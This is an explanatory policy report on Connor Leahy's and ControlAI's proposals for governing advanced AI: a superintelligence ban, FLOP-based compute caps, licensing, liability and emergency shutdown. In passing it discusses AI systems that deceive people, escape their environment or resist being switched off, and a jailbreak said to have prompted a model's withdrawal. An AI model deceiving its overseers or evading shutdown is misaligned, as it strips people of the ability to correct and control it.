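# Connor Leahy's policy proposals for advanced AI: compute caps, licensing, liability and an international institution

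## What Leahy has proposed, and who wrote the plans

Connor Leahy, a German-American AI researcher and entrepreneur, campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. He has also backed four narrower policies: limits on the computing power used to train a model, licences for frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), legal liability for the harm AI systems cause, and an international institution for advanced AI. Colleagues and allies wrote most of the detailed plans. Leahy has contributed mainly through testimony, interviews and briefings for lawmakers.

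Leahy came to policy from building language models. In July 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, an open-source research collective, with Sid Black and Leo Gao, at first to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3. The group released a large text dataset called The Pile and then a series of models. The last from Leahy's time there was GPT-NeoX-20B, in February 2022. A month later he co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company, and became its chief executive. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a non-profit he had advised, as its US Director. The Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications' *Evidence* (2026) records that he gave that title when he testified to the Canadian Senate by video on 15 April 2026, though ControlAI's profile page, *Connor Leahy*, lists him as "US Executive Director". The job is mostly lobbying. ControlAI says it has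 briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025 on extinction risk and the case for a global prohibition.

### A ban and four instruments

Leahy thinks ordinary product regulation fails for superintelligence. It lets companies build first, while regulators set standards for what reaches the market, courts deal with failures, and the rules improve after each accident. He thinks nobody can write the standard for superintelligence. Developers grow a neural network from data instead of coding it line by line, and he told the senators that developers do not understand what goes on inside it. After the first serious failure, there might also be nobody able to order a recall, if the system could already outcompete people in science, persuasion and warfare. He also thinks governments are too slow. In Technology and Security's *AI, AGI, tech governance and tech power with Connor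 Leahy*, a podcast from late 2024, he said that the technology changes within months or weeks, while governments need years or decades.

Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary who testified beside him in April 2026, accepted part of this. She pointed out that risk management presumes society can live with some rate of error, so the law should also set no-go zones. She still wanted risk-management duties at the core of any statute, because other countries are writing similar duties, which makes the laws easier to fit together, and because she did not see governments cooperating as widely as Leahy's plan needs.

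A ban on superintelligence prohibits an outcome but does not specify how an official would recognise, well in advance, that a company was heading towards it. In Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, a 2026 interview, the host Joel Beasley pressed Leahy for a number, perhaps billions of parameters. Leahy gave none. He said that there is a line but nobody knows where it is, and compared AI development to driving through thick fog towards a cliff. For legal purposes, ControlAI borrows a definition from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Leahy paraphrased it as autonomous software that could possibly threaten the existence of the United States government. He agreed that this is very broad and said that the scale of the danger justifies it.

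A definition like that tells a prosecutor what the law is about. An engineer could not use it to find out whether next week's training run is legal, and this is roughly the gap that the four instruments fill:

- With a compute limit, officials have something to measure.
- Under a licensing system, a developer must ask permission before going ahead.
- Liability rules settle who pays for harm. Under strict liability, the version associated with Leahy's programme, the developer pays whether or not it was careless.
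- An international institution gives states a body to enforce the rules across borders.

Leahy told the Senate committee that a nuclear regulator issues a licence only after the designers have submitted a detailed case for why a reactor is safe, and that nobody currently knows how to write such a case for superintelligence. Requiring one for a licence would in practice ban superintelligence until researchers worked out how to write it. Leahy expects the requirement to help that research, since researchers and companies have little incentive to develop these methods today.

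### FLOP and training compute

A limit on training needs a unit. The one in general use is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: a single piece of arithmetic on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. To train a language model, developers feed text through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and nudge those numbers after each batch so that the predictions improve. Every step costs arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of FLOP over the whole run, and for models of the usual design a common rule of thumb estimates it as

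$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. About two of the six operations go on making each prediction, and the other four on working out how to correct the parameters. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives roughly 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the usual figure of 4 × 10^25. Estimates for the original GPT-4 run to about 2 × 10^25.

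Hardware makes these exponents easier to picture. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of that generation, sustains around 4 × 10^14 operations per second in real training. On one such chip, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the size at which one proposed cap would bite, would take about 79 years. A cluster of 16,000 chips, about what Meta used for Llama 3 405B, would finish it in under two days, and would need some ten weeks for the Llama run itself. (FLOP per second is a speed, while FLOP is a total. News reports often mix them up.)

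Regulators like the measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, either from the planned model and dataset or from the number of chips and the time booked on them. Nobody can calculate in advance what the finished model will be able to do. But FLOP measure only the compute that goes into training, so as algorithms become more efficient, the same number of FLOP produces a more capable system.

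The proposals set two kinds of compute threshold. A developer needs permission or must meet safety duties above an oversight threshold, and training above a compute cap is forbidden.

### The documents

Two papers from October 2023 set out the early designs. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes a single international body that alone would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI. *Taking control*, written for the run-up to the UK's AI Safety Summit, combines this body with other measures. It attributes the extinction risk mainly to scaling, which means building ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque systems, and does not consider most applied AI, such as cancer detection, part of the problem. *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan for preventing superintelligence for 20 years, followed a year later. *The Compendium*, published at around the same time, is a long argument about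 the race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human breadth).

| Document | Date | Authors | Leahy's connection | What it proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* | October 2023 | Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti, Claire Dennis | Not an author; Miotti worked at Conjecture, the other two did not | One international developer of the most advanced AI, and a moratorium for everyone else |
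| *Taking control* | October 2023 | Andrea Miotti, Akash Wasil | Not an author; Miotti worked at Conjecture | MAGIC, a global compute cap, and safety evidence from developers before they proceed |
| *A Narrow Path* | October 2024 | ControlAI staff | Not an author; now directs ControlAI's US work | Compute thresholds, licensing and a treaty |
| *The Compendium* | Late 2024 | Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti, Adam Shimi | Co-author | Regulation before dangerous capabilities appear; civic action |

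*The Compendium* is the only one of the four with Leahy's name on it, and the least like a bill. Leahy, Alfour and colleagues announced it as a collection of arguments that had mostly appeared elsewhere, and said they would keep revising it. Its main demand is that governments abandon what it calls the reactive framework, in which regulators wait for a model to cross some dangerous threshold before acting. It argues that people dispute a threshold most when a system reaches it, dismissing each advance as routine and redefining "real" AI as something more advanced. Many of the book-length document's practical suggestions are for citizens outside government, under the headings of civics, communication and coordination.

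*A Narrow Path* contains the detailed measures, and Leahy's support for it comes through his work with ControlAI. ControlAI's campaign page, *How to Help*, describes a plan to design policies against superintelligence and its precursor technologies and then persuade lawmakers to adopt them. It refers readers to *A Narrow Path* for the details. Leahy leads the effort to persuade lawmakers in the United States. His own statements support the same general approach. On 15 April 2026 he told the senators that countries should commit not to build superintelligence within their borders, enforce that commitment at home, and use sanctions or other means against countries that do not comply. He did not mention *A Narrow Path* there or in the *Modern CTO* interview, so it would be a stretch to credit him personally with its thresholds or treaty bodies.

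### From a pause to a crime

In March 2023, Leahy signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By October, ahead of the UK summit, he was working with ControlAI to press governments for a pause on all AGI development. Miotti and his co-authors published their designs that month.

A year later, Leahy was discussing more familiar forms of regulation. California's governor had just vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI developers liable for catastrophic damage, and Leahy was scornful of the companies that had fought it. He argued on the *Technology and Security* podcast that if their systems could never do $500 million of damage, the liability should not trouble them, and if they could, the case for regulation was obvious. He called the bill a bare minimum, backed liability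 and emergency shutdown protocols as the kind of thing powerful technology needs, and said that if governments regulated software the way they regulate aircraft or nuclear power, "we would mostly be fine". That position is notably milder than his later one, but it is still demanding, because new airliners and reactors need approval before they can carry passengers or start up. He also thought national AI safety institutes were much better than nothing, and cited the moratorium on human cloning as proof that countries can agree not to pursue a technology.

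By 1 December 2025, Leahy was putting prohibition first. In his opening statement, printed in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2025), he asked Canada to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, begin negotiating an international agreement against it, and prevent its development on Canadian soil. The agreement would also restrict precursors such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Leahy still supported liability as well. When a member asked about deepfakes and cyberattacks, he and his Conjecture colleague Gabriel Alfour both said AI companies should be liable for misuse of their systems, but they limited this to current and near-future AI. For systems that nobody could control, the answer given in that exchange was to regulate development itself, because a court could not bring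 such a system back under control.

In his Senate testimony four months later, Leahy repeated the first two requests. He replaced the third, a domestic ban, with a request that the government monitor the threat and prepare plans for it, although under questioning he said that attempting to build superintelligence should be illegal. Internationally, he favoured "trust but verify", a phrase from Cold War arms control, and said only law enforcement and the military were strong enough to back it. Asked whether each country should convene academics, industry and government as a first step towards an international group, he supported the idea but said he was no expert on the correct forum. This is quite different from MAGIC, in which a single body would do all the most advanced development.

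In the *Modern CTO* interview, Leahy said the law should punish attempts to build superintelligence even when they fail, as it does with nuclear bombs, and that governments should regulate the precursors, above all AI that builds AI. He wanted the National Security Agency to have insight into that work at the companies. ControlAI was drafting a bill along these lines, which he expected to see on its website within weeks or months. *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (Ashby, 2026) summarises an interview published on 26 August in which Leahy again called for superintelligence to be illegal globally. He argued that any nation that built it would be destroyed, because it would be an adversary rather than a weapon.

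Most conspicuously, Leahy did not mention a compute cap to the senators or to Beasley, who had all but invited one. He did not bring up MAGIC or developer liability on either occasion, and he mentioned licensing only to the senators, in the comparison with nuclear reactors. He also told them that he does not advocate slowing the construction of data centres, because he thinks power would then shift to countries outside the West. A cap on the size of a single training run is compatible with that position, since it does not limit how many data centres a country builds. But the same worry would count against a cap that one country adopted alone, and it may be part of why he now emphasises verification between states so much.

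None of this amounts to a retraction, since one appearance was before a committee studying communications technology, the other was on a general-interest podcast, and ControlAI still directs readers to *A Narrow Path*, which includes the thresholds and licences. But Leahy has changed what he asks governments to watch. In the 2023 papers the warning sign was the size of a training run, whereas in 2026 he talks mainly about research that automates AI development, for which he has not given a numerical threshold.

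## Compute thresholds and a cap on training

In 2023, Leahy and his colleagues wanted governments to monitor the size of training runs. Governments can attach three different rules to a FLOP figure: a compute cap, an oversight threshold, or a reporting duty, which only requires a developer to tell the government about a large run. No government has enacted a cap, and the two best-known official figures are used in the milder rules.

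President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the Commerce Department of any training run above 10^26 FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. The department had no power to block a run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, uses the same threshold and requires developers above it to publish safety information and report serious incidents.

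The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A developer that meets these duties may train a model of any size without permission. The duties took effect in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could begin fining developers a year later.

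### Leahy's argument for a low limit

In a 2023 debate with Leahy, George Hotz, a programmer famous for unlocking the iPhone, brought up a proposal he had heard Leahy make on a podcast to limit the FLOP that anyone may use. Leahy interrupted to add that the limit would be temporary.

Hotz liked the idea of a ceiling but objected to Leahy's, which he took to be somewhere near GPT-3 or GPT-4. He thought the frightening point would come much later, when a single day's run could use as much computation as the whole of human history. Leahy gave two reasons for setting the limit so low. First, he said that "the boring default answer is conservatism", and with all of humanity at stake he wanted a few years' pause to work out how intelligence grows with scale. Second, he said that nobody knows how little compute a dangerous system needs, though he admitted this reason was more speculative. He called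 GPT-3 and GPT-4 the "dumbest possible way to build AI" and thought that a run of about their size, with far better methods, might produce a system able to outdo humanity. He added that he could be badly wrong and that the arguments for a higher limit were reasonable.

The speculative reason also counts against a cap. If better methods could make a GPT-4-sized run dangerous, they could presumably do the same for a smaller run a few years later, and a cap limits only FLOP. Leahy came close to making this point when Hotz suggested limiting each organisation's share of the world's compute instead, perhaps to 20%. Leahy answered that this assumes everyone has equally good software, and that more than a hundred actors already had enough compute to "break the world" if they found the right program. A cap on single runs would leave those actors with their chips, but it would still make it harder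 to reach a dangerous system by scaling up known methods, which is what frontier developers were mostly doing in 2023.

### The 10^24 FLOP cap

Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, developed the idea into a scheme with two compute thresholds, one for oversight and a higher one that acts as a cap. Below the oversight threshold, developers have no new duties. Between the two, a company may train a model only if it convinces a regulator that the extinction risk is acceptably low. Above the cap, only MAGIC may train a model. The cap starts at 10^24 FLOP, which they describe as "around the size of ChatGPT". They give no number for the oversight threshold, so it is unclear how much commercial work would need permission.

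*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) uses the same two thresholds under different names and suggests the same figure of 10^24 in a footnote.

Why that number? Miotti and Wasil observe that hardware has driven much of AI's progress, that GPT-4 had already scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam, and that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave even odds of AGI by 2028. New algorithms were also making systems more powerful at any given level of compute, so they wanted a margin. Against this, they note that the vast majority of AI development needs far less than 10^24 FLOP and could carry on. These are reasons for a low cap, but they would support 3 × 10^23 or 3 × 10^24 about as well. (The paper also gets the trade-off backwards. It warns that a cap set "too low" would allow others to develop AGI outside MAGIC, when a cap set too high would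 do that.)

The argument for regulating compute at all is stronger. Algorithms and data are information, which people can copy and hide. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that compute is physical and easy to detect. They add that every kind of AI system needs it, so a rule on compute would still apply if designs changed. They also cite an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model. *Beyond the Threshold*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the supply of AI chips is also concentrated, which gives governments a second place to enforce a rule.

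Hausenloy and colleagues argue that governments could enforce the cap at home without any new monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of training runs for business reasons. This seems too optimistic. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, which puts an upper limit on the FLOP the customer could have used. But the customer could be training one model, training twenty, or running a finished one for its users. It could also split a run between providers, and several of the largest developers own their data centres. The paper accepts that a lasting moratorium would require governments to monitor the chips, which most companies could buy at the time of writing without anyone keeping track.

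### ControlAI's later figures

*A Narrow Path* also proposes a licensing system based on compute thresholds, alongside bans on capabilities such as self-improvement, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a comparison of several plans. ControlAI's policy brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* gives specific thresholds for a system of this type. A developer would need a licence to train a model above 10^25 FLOP, and a data centre or cloud company would need one to operate above 10^17 FLOP per second.

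Both figures are oversight thresholds, and the brief has no compute cap. In 2023, Miotti and Wasil would have banned a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the brief, that run needs no training licence, and one ten times larger would be legal with a licence. ControlAI now bases its prohibitions on what a system can do. It would forbid superintelligence, and AI systems that improve other AI systems, whatever the size of the training run.

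The data-centre threshold is low enough to cover small sites. An H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, so about 100 of them would reach it. A site running constantly at 10^17 FLOP per second would take more than three years to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is probably this low so that a developer cannot avoid notice by spreading a run over many small sites.

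### What a 10^24 FLOP run requires

A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second performs about 3.5 × 10^19 in a day. For a run at the 2023 cap, that gives

$$\frac{10^{24}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 86{,}400} \approx 29{,}000 \text{ chip-days}$$

so 1,000 chips would finish in about 29 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs a hundred times as much. The same 1,000 chips would take about eight years, and a developer that wanted the model within a month would need 100,000.

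The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has drafted an international agreement that also sets its cap at 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run of that size costs around a million dollars. A start-up or a well-funded university could afford that, so a cap at this level would restrict more than a handful of giant companies.

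The limit was also well below the frontier when Miotti and Wasil proposed it. The original GPT-4, on sale since March 2023, had used about twenty times as much compute. Two models that anyone can download are closer to the limit but still above it. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used 5 × 10^24. A cap on new training would not remove these models from the computers that already hold them, and people can adapt them with far less compute than the original training took.

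Keep the Future Human's *Example implementation of a gate closure* is an alternative design with a far higher cap. It would forbid training only above 10^27 FLOP, about fifty times what the original GPT-4 used. A developer with 100,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach that limit.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

The main objection to a cap is that algorithmic efficiency keeps rising. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019, halving about every 16 months.

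Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a much faster rate in recent models. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. Then they assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as

$$C = k \log F + b$$

where *k* measures how much extra capability comes from multiplying the compute, and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared large and small models within three generations of Meta's Llama, where the training recipe stayed the same and only the compute varied. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. If *b* rises by that much and capability stays constant, the compute needed falls each year by a factor of

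$$\exp\left(\frac{0.297}{0.168}\right) \approx 6$$

If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, it improves 216-fold over three years. A regulator would then have to lower a cap of 10^24 FLOP to about 5 × 10^21 FLOP to keep the permitted capability at its starting level.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50, mostly because the three Llama generations imply different values of *k*. For only the models with the best algorithms for their date, the central estimate was ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. The table applies several of these rates to a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP and shows how long a run at the lowered cap would take on one standard server with eight chips.

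| Yearly efficiency gain | Gain over three years | Cap that holds capability constant | Time on one eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (no gain) | 1 | 10^24 FLOP | 10 years |
| 3× | 27 | 4 × 10^22 | 4 to 5 months |
| 6× | 216 | 5 × 10^21 | 17 days |
| 9× | 729 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 5 days |
| 50× | 125,000 | 8 × 10^18 | 42 minutes |

If the cap stayed at 10^24 FLOP and algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, developers working within it would make up GPT-4's twentyfold advantage in about 20 months. They would then keep improving, but more slowly. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability has risen by about 0.55 units a year, and that better algorithms alone would add around 0.3 with compute held fixed (the range is 0.1 to 0.5). On the central figures, a fixed cap would roughly halve the pace of progress. That is a substantial delay, and Leahy did ask for a temporary limit,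 but it would not prevent superintelligence.

The table may overstate or understate how capable small runs have become. Ho and colleagues assume that efficiency improves equally at every scale, but they say it may improve faster for runs of 10^25 FLOP than for runs of 10^21. If so, small runs have gained less than the table implies, and the cap would not need to fall as far. They also leave out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. A developer under a cap would have good reason to use distillation, since powerful models already exist to learn from, and distillation would make small runs more capable than the table implies.

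A cap on the size of a single training run may also do little to slow efficiency gains, because it would still allow the thousands of smaller experiments that produce them.

### Compute spent after training

A training cap also doesn't count the computation a model does once people start using it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that laws on frontier AI are largely based on the assumption that progress comes from larger pretraining, the long initial run over a huge collection of text. Companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer. Each reasoning token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 10,000 of them uses 2 × 10^15 FLOP, or about five seconds on one chip. A million such answers use 2 × 10^21 FLOP, none of which counts toward the training total. If the developer then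 trains the model on its best answers, the regulator has to decide whether to count the FLOP used to produce them.

On Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), Leahy discussed AutoGPT, a program that runs GPT-4 in a loop so that it sets itself tasks, searches the web and acts on what it finds. "AutoGPT-type systems are the way I expect the world to end," he said, though he did not mean the version that existed then. Building the loop takes no extra training, but a 10^24 cap would have helped at the time by blocking GPT-4 itself. The cap offers less protection once a smaller training run can produce an equally good model.

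Keep the Future Human deals with this by also limiting how fast a system may run, to 10^20 FLOP per second. At the training rate used above, reaching that limit would take about 250,000 chips, so it would constrain only enormous deployments.

### Lowering the cap

Hausenloy and colleagues write that a compute threshold may become unworkable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper, so they propose lowering it over time. Miotti and Wasil would leave the adjustments to MAGIC, whose member states would meet at least once a year to discuss changes. At the central estimate of efficiency gains, members meeting annually would have to cut the cap to a sixth of its previous level each time.

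The effect of a lower cap on ordinary AI work depends on how widely efficiency gains spread. A developer with the latest methods could in principle build the same model as before with fewer FLOP, but many would fall behind, since not everyone has those methods and the sixfold figure comes from general-purpose language models. Scientific models may improve at different rates. EvolutionaryScale, a biology company, used slightly more than 10^24 FLOP in 2024 to train ESM3, which designs proteins, so even the original cap would have caught some scientific work. A cap of 5 × 10^21 would be less than a sixtieth of the compute used to train GPT-3, a model from 2020. Miotti and Wasil's assurance that most developers would notice nothing was reasonable for 2023, but it becomes harder to defend each time the cap is lowered.

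Enforcement quickly gets harder as the threshold falls. At 10^24 FLOP, inspectors are looking for roughly 1,000 chips running for a month, at a cost of about $1 million. At 5 × 10^21, they are looking for one server running for 17 days, at a cost of perhaps $5,000. Many companies and university departments own a server like that, so inspectors could no longer focus on Heim's 30 or so actors. MIRI's draft would monitor runs of 10^22 FLOP or more, a threshold eight chips can reach in about five weeks. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on that draft, would move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres, fit the chips with tamper-resistant monitoring and track new chips from the factory. This is a serious enforcement plan, but it goes far beyond asking cloud companies for records they already keep.

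The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead proposes regulating how companies divide up their compute. In one option, they must spend at least about 70% on running models for outside customers and 25% on safety research that outsiders can inspect. That leaves 5% for everything else, including training and the small experiments that a per-run cap does not cover. Regulators would not have to recalculate a FLOP limit after each new algorithm, but they would need to see in detail what companies do with their chips. A company could also do more research within its 5% by buying more chips.

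The remaining option is to slow algorithmic progress. *The Closing Window* would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, as well as research on distributed training, which lets a developer spread one run across distant sites. This would protect the cap, but it loses much of the advantage of regulating compute, since a small team can develop a better training method without a large data centre and email it to anyone. For a plan meant to last as long as the one in *A Narrow Path*, it is hard to see an alternative. If efficiency kept rising sixfold a year for 20 years, a regulator would have to lower the cap to less arithmetic than a phone does in a thousandth of a second. Progress would surely run into limits before then, but a FLOP figure could become useless within the first few years.

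## Licences before development and liability after harm

A compute threshold determines which training runs a rule covers, but the government still has to decide what to require of the developer. It can require a licence before the developer trains or releases a model. It can also make the developer liable, so that a court can order the developer to pay after someone has suffered harm.

Whether an AI developer has to pay for harm it causes may depend on fault. If a demolition crew takes every reasonable precaution and its blast still sends a rock through a neighbour's roof, the neighbour gets nothing under negligence, the ordinary rule, which requires showing that the crew was careless. Under strict liability, the crew pays anyway. American courts apply strict liability to activities they consider "abnormally dangerous", such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. In *Your AI Breaks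 It? You Buy It*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for treating frontier AI development in much the same way.

There is little documentation of Leahy's own support for licences or liability. In *Asking Big Tech to police AI is like turning to 'oil companies'*, Pringle (2024) reported for Fortune on his remarks about payment for harm at a London conference in April 2024. Leahy said that oil companies are not responsible for solving climate change, and that governments should stop them causing it or "at least make them pay to clean it up". His later remarks on liability, on a podcast that year and to Canadian MPs in December 2025, were also brief, and he did not ask for strict liability by name in them. His closest documented statement to an endorsement of licences is his comparison with nuclear reactors in April 2026.

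### ControlAI's three licences

Licensing belongs to the first phase of *A Narrow Path*, which consists of national measures that countries would adopt immediately. ControlAI set out a version for the United States in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), which it sent to the White House a year before Leahy joined ControlAI's staff.

A company that wanted to train a model above 10^25 FLOP would need a training licence. Its application would include a detailed plan for managing the risks of the model's development and intended use, including shutdown procedures. The operator of a large enough data centre would need a compute licence, and would have to track its chips and check its customers' identities, much as banks do. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application licence, and would have to declare the application's purpose and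 the sector it was for. ControlAI wants this last licence so that a company cannot get a general-purpose model approved by describing one narrow use. An application very similar to an approved one would get its licence automatically.

The regulator would look like the US Securities and Exchange Commission, with commissioners from both parties whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. A separate board of experts would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. ControlAI would ban superintelligence and AI that improves other AI. It would also ban systems of any size that escape their assigned environment or are "unbounded", meaning they lack a robust safety case for their worrying capabilities.

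ControlAI listed no penalties in that submission, but *A Narrow Path* proposes severe ones. A regulator could stop a training run or a whole project, revoke licences permanently, have teams fired and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases it could dissolve the company and auction its assets. Prosecution could deter engineers even at a company rich enough to treat fines as a cost of doing business. The threat of dissolution is less credible, because a government might hesitate to close a company whose models much of the economy uses.

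### Evidence that a system is safe

In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil had asked for more than a risk plan. They wanted developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety before proceeding, and government inspectors to verify it. They were arguing against responsible scaling policies, which Anthropic and the testing group ARC Evaluations were promoting in 2023. Under such a policy, a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities as they grow and decides for itself which safeguards the results require.

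Miotti and Wasil object that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because development continues until a test finds danger. Testers can only look for dangers they have thought of, and users often discover what a model can do long after release. The company also judges its own compliance, and could drop its policy if it thought a competitor was about to do something worse. Even a test that worked might not help much, since Anthropic admitted in its policy at the time that it did not yet know what safeguards an AGI-like system would need.

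A government could fix the lack of enforcement by turning the policies into law, but that would not shift the burden of proof. This second problem is the stronger part of the criticism, because if the first clear sign of danger is a system that nobody can control, a rule that applies only after that sign appears is useless.

Miotti and Wasil suggest that a developer might have to show that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, that it can stop the system from ever producing certain content, and that getting round the safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. At a minimum, they want compelling evidence that the system will not deceive people of its own accord. They also cite the US nuclear regulator's goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of dying from cancer. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates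 of its pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for a neural network, and Miotti and Wasil concede that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety".

A regulator who applied the rule honestly would therefore refuse every application, and licensing would become a ban starting at the oversight threshold, well short of superintelligence. But Miotti and Wasil want to allow some risky commercial development between their two thresholds, so they presumably intend a standard that some applicants could meet.

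The effect of licensing depends heavily on what evidence of safety the regulator accepts. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, where "safe enough" means that the risk is not unacceptable. The easiest case to make is that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. But the developer would have to support it with the same capability tests that Miotti and Wasil distrust, and the argument fails once models are strong enough to cause one. A regulator who accepted this argument would license weak systems and refuse stronger ones, which is roughly what Leahy wants, though nobody could say in advance where approvals would stop.

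ControlAI's training licence looks easier to get, because a company can write a risk plan without proving that the plan will work. The prohibitions may be the bigger obstacle. When ControlAI announced *A Narrow Path* online, it defended the ban on AI improving AI by saying that the ban covers only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by humans, and that these are a very small part of AI activity. A reader replied that the definition seems to cover nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT. ControlAI may be right if every software project is counted, but the definition does cover nearly all commercially important AI.

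### Emergency shutdown

A regulator could still license a system that turned out to be dangerous, so Miotti and Wasil also propose a "kill switch". Developers would register every run above a FLOP threshold in a government database. A small team of officials would watch for trouble, using data-centre monitoring, audits, whistleblowers and a direct line to each company. If the risk passed a set level, they would order the developer or its compute provider to halt training or cut off access to the model.

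The officials would run drills every few months. In one suggested drill, they imagine that a new prompting technique lets ChatGPT users carry out highly dangerous cyberattacks, and they work with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Officials would learn whether they can reach the right people and how long a company takes to act, but they would learn nothing about a system that tried to avoid being switched off.

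The company would also keep control of the shutdown switch. A reader of *A Narrow Path* worried that firms would be slow to use it because shutdowns would be so costly, and suggested giving the regulator direct control and letting companies sue over needless shutdowns. That seems a sensible trade, though it would need technical controls in the chips or data centres.

In June 2026 the US government tried something close to this without rehearsing it first. The Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the government apparently acted after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. The 2023 drill used a very similar scenario. Transformer thought that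 a licensing regime might be necessary but called this decision arbitrary, since the government had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger. Officials can evidently get a model withdrawn when one company hosts it, but they were much less prepared to decide when they should.

A shutdown order comes too late for open models because, as Just Security points out, nobody can withdraw a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) once a developer has published them.

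### The burden on smaller developers

Some of the largest companies welcomed licensing early, which made critics suspicious. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to US senators that the most capable systems might need licences. Microsoft backed licences for both models and data centres the same month, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023). These are close to two of the three licences that ControlAI later proposed.

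AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* describes the lobbying as a form of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. It also warns of concentrated power. If most employers screened applicants with the same company's model, for example, its mistake could shut a person out of most jobs. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) predicts that everyone outside a few companies would lose access to the most advanced AI. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* raises a practical objection, noting that a government can license airwaves because they are scarce, while anyone can download an open model.

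Supporters of licensing can reply that only the largest runs need permission. This is a good answer for Miotti and Wasil's design, since developers below the oversight threshold would have no new duties. It also holds for ControlAI's training licence. MIRI estimates that 10^24 FLOP costs a million dollars, so a run that needed this licence would cost around $10 million, more than most start-ups or universities would spend on one model.

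ControlAI's other two licences would affect small operators as well as large ones. The compute licence covers quite small data centres, and the application licence has no size limit, so a two-person company building a tutoring app on a licensed model would have to apply. Automatic approval would help those who copied an existing product. Open models would be hard to release, because a developer that publishes its weights cannot make everyone who downloads them apply for an application licence, and a regulator might well refuse to approve the release for that reason.

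The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an alternative that would regulate large AI developers as companies, as governments regulate banks and insurers, instead of regulating particular models or uses. This would spare the two-person company and would not depend on a FLOP threshold that better algorithms keep making obsolete. But it would not cover a small team that found a cheap way to build a dangerous system.

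Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute had nearly the opposite worry. She told The Verge (*The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*) that licences could become a "superficial checkbox exercise" for companies that then face no real liability when their systems go wrong. A licensing law could avoid this by stating that holding a licence is not a defence in court.

### Weil's case for liability

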